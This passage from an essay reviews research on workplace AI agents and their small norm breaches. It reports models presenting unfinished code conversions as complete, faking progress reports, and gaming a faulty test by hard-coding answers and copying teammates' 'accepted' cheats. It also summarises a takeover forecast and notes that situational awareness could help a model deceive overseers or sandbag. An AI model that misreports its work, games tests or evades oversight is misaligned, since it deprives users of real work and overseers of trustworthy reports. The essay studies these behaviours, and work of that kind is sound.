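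In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running several jobs at once. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests passed. In its report, the model presented this as a deliberate choice that kept the old versions available. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it acknowledged that it hadn't. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages, and reported that the job was done.

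Greenblatt attributes this mainly to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns good grades. If a grader can't easily check a piece of work, a model may get a better grade by making it look complete than by completing it, a tendency he calls "apparent-success-seeking". He does not think the models are pursuing a coherent hostile goal or sabotaging anything, but he believes the problem would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it. More capable models might pursue the appearance of success over longer periods, tamper with the evidence people use to judge them, and in the end take control. People will also need to rely on AI for safety research, much of which is very hard to check.

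The evidence for the everyday faults is one experienced user's account of unusually demanding work, and Greenblatt says it is often unclear whether a particular fault comes from bad incentives or limited ability. The path from these faults to a takeover is a forecast. But his explanation of the faults is plausible, and it also fits some of the office incidents. Ratliff's agent phoned him with invented progress, and Every's agents gave long excuses for work they had not done. Similar incentives may help explain why coding agents write working code that maintainers would reject, if their training rewarded passing tests more than satisfying maintainers.

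The explanation has limits, because even perfect graders in training could have addressed only some of these violations. They would have penalised the invented progress, and they might have made the agent in the team channel less prone to long answers, if past graders had mistaken length for thoroughness. But they could not have taught it that an emoji in this channel means someone has taken on a request, or told it who had muted the channel, because the channel did not exist during training.

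Overselling also lacks one of the four features of a chronic minor norm violation, because it isn't local. Hardly any workplace wants an agent to report unfinished work as finished, so developers can train against it before release. Greenblatt's argument is therefore mostly about a related but separate problem. The two problems overlap when an agent that has annoyed people makes itself look good, for instance by explaining the breach away or apologising without changing its behaviour. Its colleagues will then find it harder to tell whether a correction worked. Training agents to report their failures honestly would help with both problems.

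### From small faults to incidents

Small violations would deserve much more attention if they regularly led to serious harm, even if their causes were separate. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) appears to offer evidence that they do. It attributes about 83% of the workplace incidents it analysed to a mismatch between how an AI system behaved and how workers wanted it to behave. The abstract refers to 1,524 incident reports and 171 work tasks, but the final analysis is considerably smaller.

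The researchers began with 1,256 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news stories. A language model identified 286 that happened at work. 202 workers and 197 developers rated how an AI system should behave in the 171 tasks, using twelve pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative, and fast or explainable. Only 93 of the tasks appeared in the incidents, which left 214 incidents to analyse.

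For each task in an incident, the language model then used the news coverage to judge whether the system showed the trait that workers did not want, and whether the opposite trait would have prevented the incident. If both were true, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. They found such a mismatch in 179 of the 214 incidents. The most common one, in 59% of the affected tasks, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise".

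This method cannot establish that the mismatches caused the incidents. The database contains only cases where something went wrong, so there is no way to tell how often equally mismatched systems cause no trouble. Mismatches could be very common. If a system had a 14% chance of a mismatch on each of twelve traits, independently of the others, about 84% of systems would have at least one, whether or not an incident followed:

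chance of at least one mismatch = 1 − 0.86^12 ≈ 84%

The claim about cause therefore rests on the second question, and for some traits the answer is nearly automatic. In several incidents, for example, legal tools invented court cases. Saying that a precise tool would not have invented them only restates what went wrong. Two researchers checked the language model's answers for 100 incidents and mostly agreed with them, which shows that the answers were sensible readings of the news stories. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their approach cannot settle causation as a controlled experiment could.

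They also trace most of the mismatches to developers, because developers in the survey wanted a different trait than workers did. They put this share at 74%, though their own counts (293 of 378 task occurrences) give 78%. But the survey asked developers in general, not the people who had built the systems in the news.

The study provides even less evidence about whether small breaches grow. It did not follow any system from an early annoyance to a later incident, and the incidents were often serious from the start. Amazon's system for managing delivery drivers, for example, dismissed people largely for poor punctuality, with little human review. Among traits closer to an office agent's manners, excessive warmth caused none of the incidents and excessive politeness caused almost none. Excessive politeness may be harmless, but the researchers point out that newspapers may not report it and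 that its effects may take time to show. Whether chronic minor violations escalate is still an open question.

### What better models would fix

Some of the problem has already faded as models have improved, and many people would expect the rest to fade too. Leibo and colleagues recall that AI safety researchers asked in 2016 how to make a cleaning robot throw away a stray sweet wrapper but put a stray mobile phone aside for its owner. At the time, researchers assumed that a designer would have to specify such common sense piece by piece. A language model has already learned that people want their phones back, and a user can tell it to behave as a human cleaner would.

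Other results support the same conclusion. After researchers reversed some of the rules in the simulated Korean household, the best models followed almost every rule they had followed before. In SCENE, only the two frontier models showed signs of learning from the group's example. Greenblatt thought it about 70% likely that the faults he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% likely that they would be almost gone.

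He also thought it very likely that similar faults would persist in work that even experts find hard to judge. A more capable agent is not necessarily more discreet. In Goel and Gurevych's test, the agent that was best at including the required information also overshared almost every time. Waymo's newer cars no longer wait for minutes behind a delivery truck, but they startle some of the pedestrians who had got used to the older, more cautious cars.

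In the incident study, mismatches accounted for most of the affected tasks throughout 2014–2025. Incidents with systems that were too fast became less common, while those with systems that were too imaginative increased after 2022, when generative AI spread. One kind of failure apparently replaced another. But these are shares of reported incidents, so they do not show whether mismatches became rarer per hour of use, and people who use a system for new tasks will find new faults in it.

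Whether a better model would prevent a violation depends on what the agent lacked. If it had the evidence and failed to use it, as Mona probably did at midnight, a better model should do better. If it lost a correction overnight, the developer needs to give it a reliable memory, which greater intelligence does not provide by itself. If the evidence never reached the agent, intelligence helps only when the agent suspects something and asks. Better models would therefore shrink the problem, and a growing share of what remained would be cases where people have not told the agent what they think. Those cases also differ most from catastrophic misalignment.

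### When the group is wrong

In the cases so far, an agent would have behaved better if it had learned the group's norms. But groups can have bad norms, and Leibo and colleagues note that a shared sense of what is appropriate can sustain harmful behaviour as well as helpful behaviour. For example, an agent that learns to fit in with a team that hides its errors will hide errors too.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested how readily AI agents pick up cheating from each other. Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run a set of tests on its code. One test had a wrong expected answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions prohibited code that singled out particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass,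 for example by making its program return the wrong answer for that one input.

Agents running on the model gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' submitted code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

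Part of the effect came from the labeling system. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When the instructions included that sentence, 44% of single agents cheated, compared with 6% of agents with an empty record when it was removed. Some agents evidently took a description of how the check worked as permission to pass it by cheating.

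Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. Telling agents that an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if it came before any approval. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, compared with 82% for one labelled as accepted in the record.

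Vaid's interpretation of the "accepted" label as a group norm is only partly convincing. No teammate rewarded a cheat or punished honesty, so the pattern lacks the social enforcement that distinguishes a norm from a common practice. From the record, agents could also learn a working method for passing a test that every honest solution failed, which may be why many copied even rejected cheats. Still, agents copied the same code more often when it was labeled "accepted", so approval clearly mattered too.

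The habit carried over more strongly within a conversation than from one agent to another. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on it, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. The forgetting that makes office agents repeat their breaches also seems to have limited the spread of a bad example, so better memory would presumably preserve bad examples along with the lessons of past breaches.

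Models also differed greatly. When the record contained an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated, while gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this happens in real teams.

These results count against simply training agents to do whatever the people or agents around them do. They may also hint at a trade-off, because a model that learns quickly from a group could also pick up the wrong things quickly. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Opus 4.7 also adapted best to group chats in SCENE, while GPT-5.5 barely improved when Winiarek and colleagues told it that a norm might be present. But two models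 are far too few to establish a trade-off, and a model may avoid copying a cheat simply because it can't make it work. Opus 5.5's behaviour at least shows that a model can see a cheat succeed and not copy it.

An agent needs some way to rank norms. A ban on cheating should outweigh a team's habits, and a team's habits should outweigh the agent's own preferred style. Developers have to supply the top of this ranking in advance, through the same training and written principles they use against more dangerous behaviour, so the remedies for small and large failures must partly overlap.

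### Competing aims within alignment

Researchers who agree that alignment matters may still want incompatible things from an AI system. In *Position*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three aims that are all called alignment. "Task reliability" means that a system does what its developers or users want. "Social judiciousness" means that it does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society where people use it. "Takeover avoidance" means that a powerful future system does not pursue undesirable effects.

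Chronic minor norm violations fit none of these neatly. An agent can complete its task reliably and still annoy its team. One annoyed team is not a social trend, although the general fraying that Edelman and colleagues fear would be. Jha and colleagues do not present their list as complete, and they recommend that writers on alignment state what they want to align and with what. Here, the aim would be to align an agent, together with its memory, permissions and place in a group, with the norms of that group, within limits that apply everywhere.

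Jha and colleagues argue that progress on one aim can set back another, because some harms come from systems that are not competent enough and others from systems that are too competent. For example, reducing hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact, could mean less misinformation. But it also makes a model more competent, which people worried about a takeover may not want without additional safeguards. Another example is situational awareness, a model's grasp of its own circumstances, including whether it is being tested. More of it might prevent some clumsy errors but also help a misaligned model deceive its overseers or deliberately underperform in safety tests. They pose both trade-offs as questions for experiments and do not report results.

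The same tension could arise with local norms. To fit in with a team, an agent must track who is present, what they object to and how they show it. An agent that learned only from people's reactions might learn which breaches they notice, and one with bad motives could use that knowledge to avoid detection. There is no evidence yet that training in local norms has this effect, but researchers could test for it by giving models the same safety evaluations before and after such training.

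Minor violations can be a distinct problem without being as urgent as catastrophic ones. Severity still matters when a company decides what to work on, and a small chance of a catastrophe can outweigh a great many unwanted messages. But work on the two problems does not always compete for the same people or money. An operator can hold messages until morning, limit how often an agent posts, add a button for marking a post as unnecessary, or make one employee responsible for the agent. None of these changes makes the model more capable or more aware of its situation, so a researcher worried about AI takeover would have little reason to object.

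The more ambitious remedies need more care. An agent with a permanent memory and access to everything its colleagues write about it would probably learn their norms much faster, but it would also know a great deal about how they supervise it.
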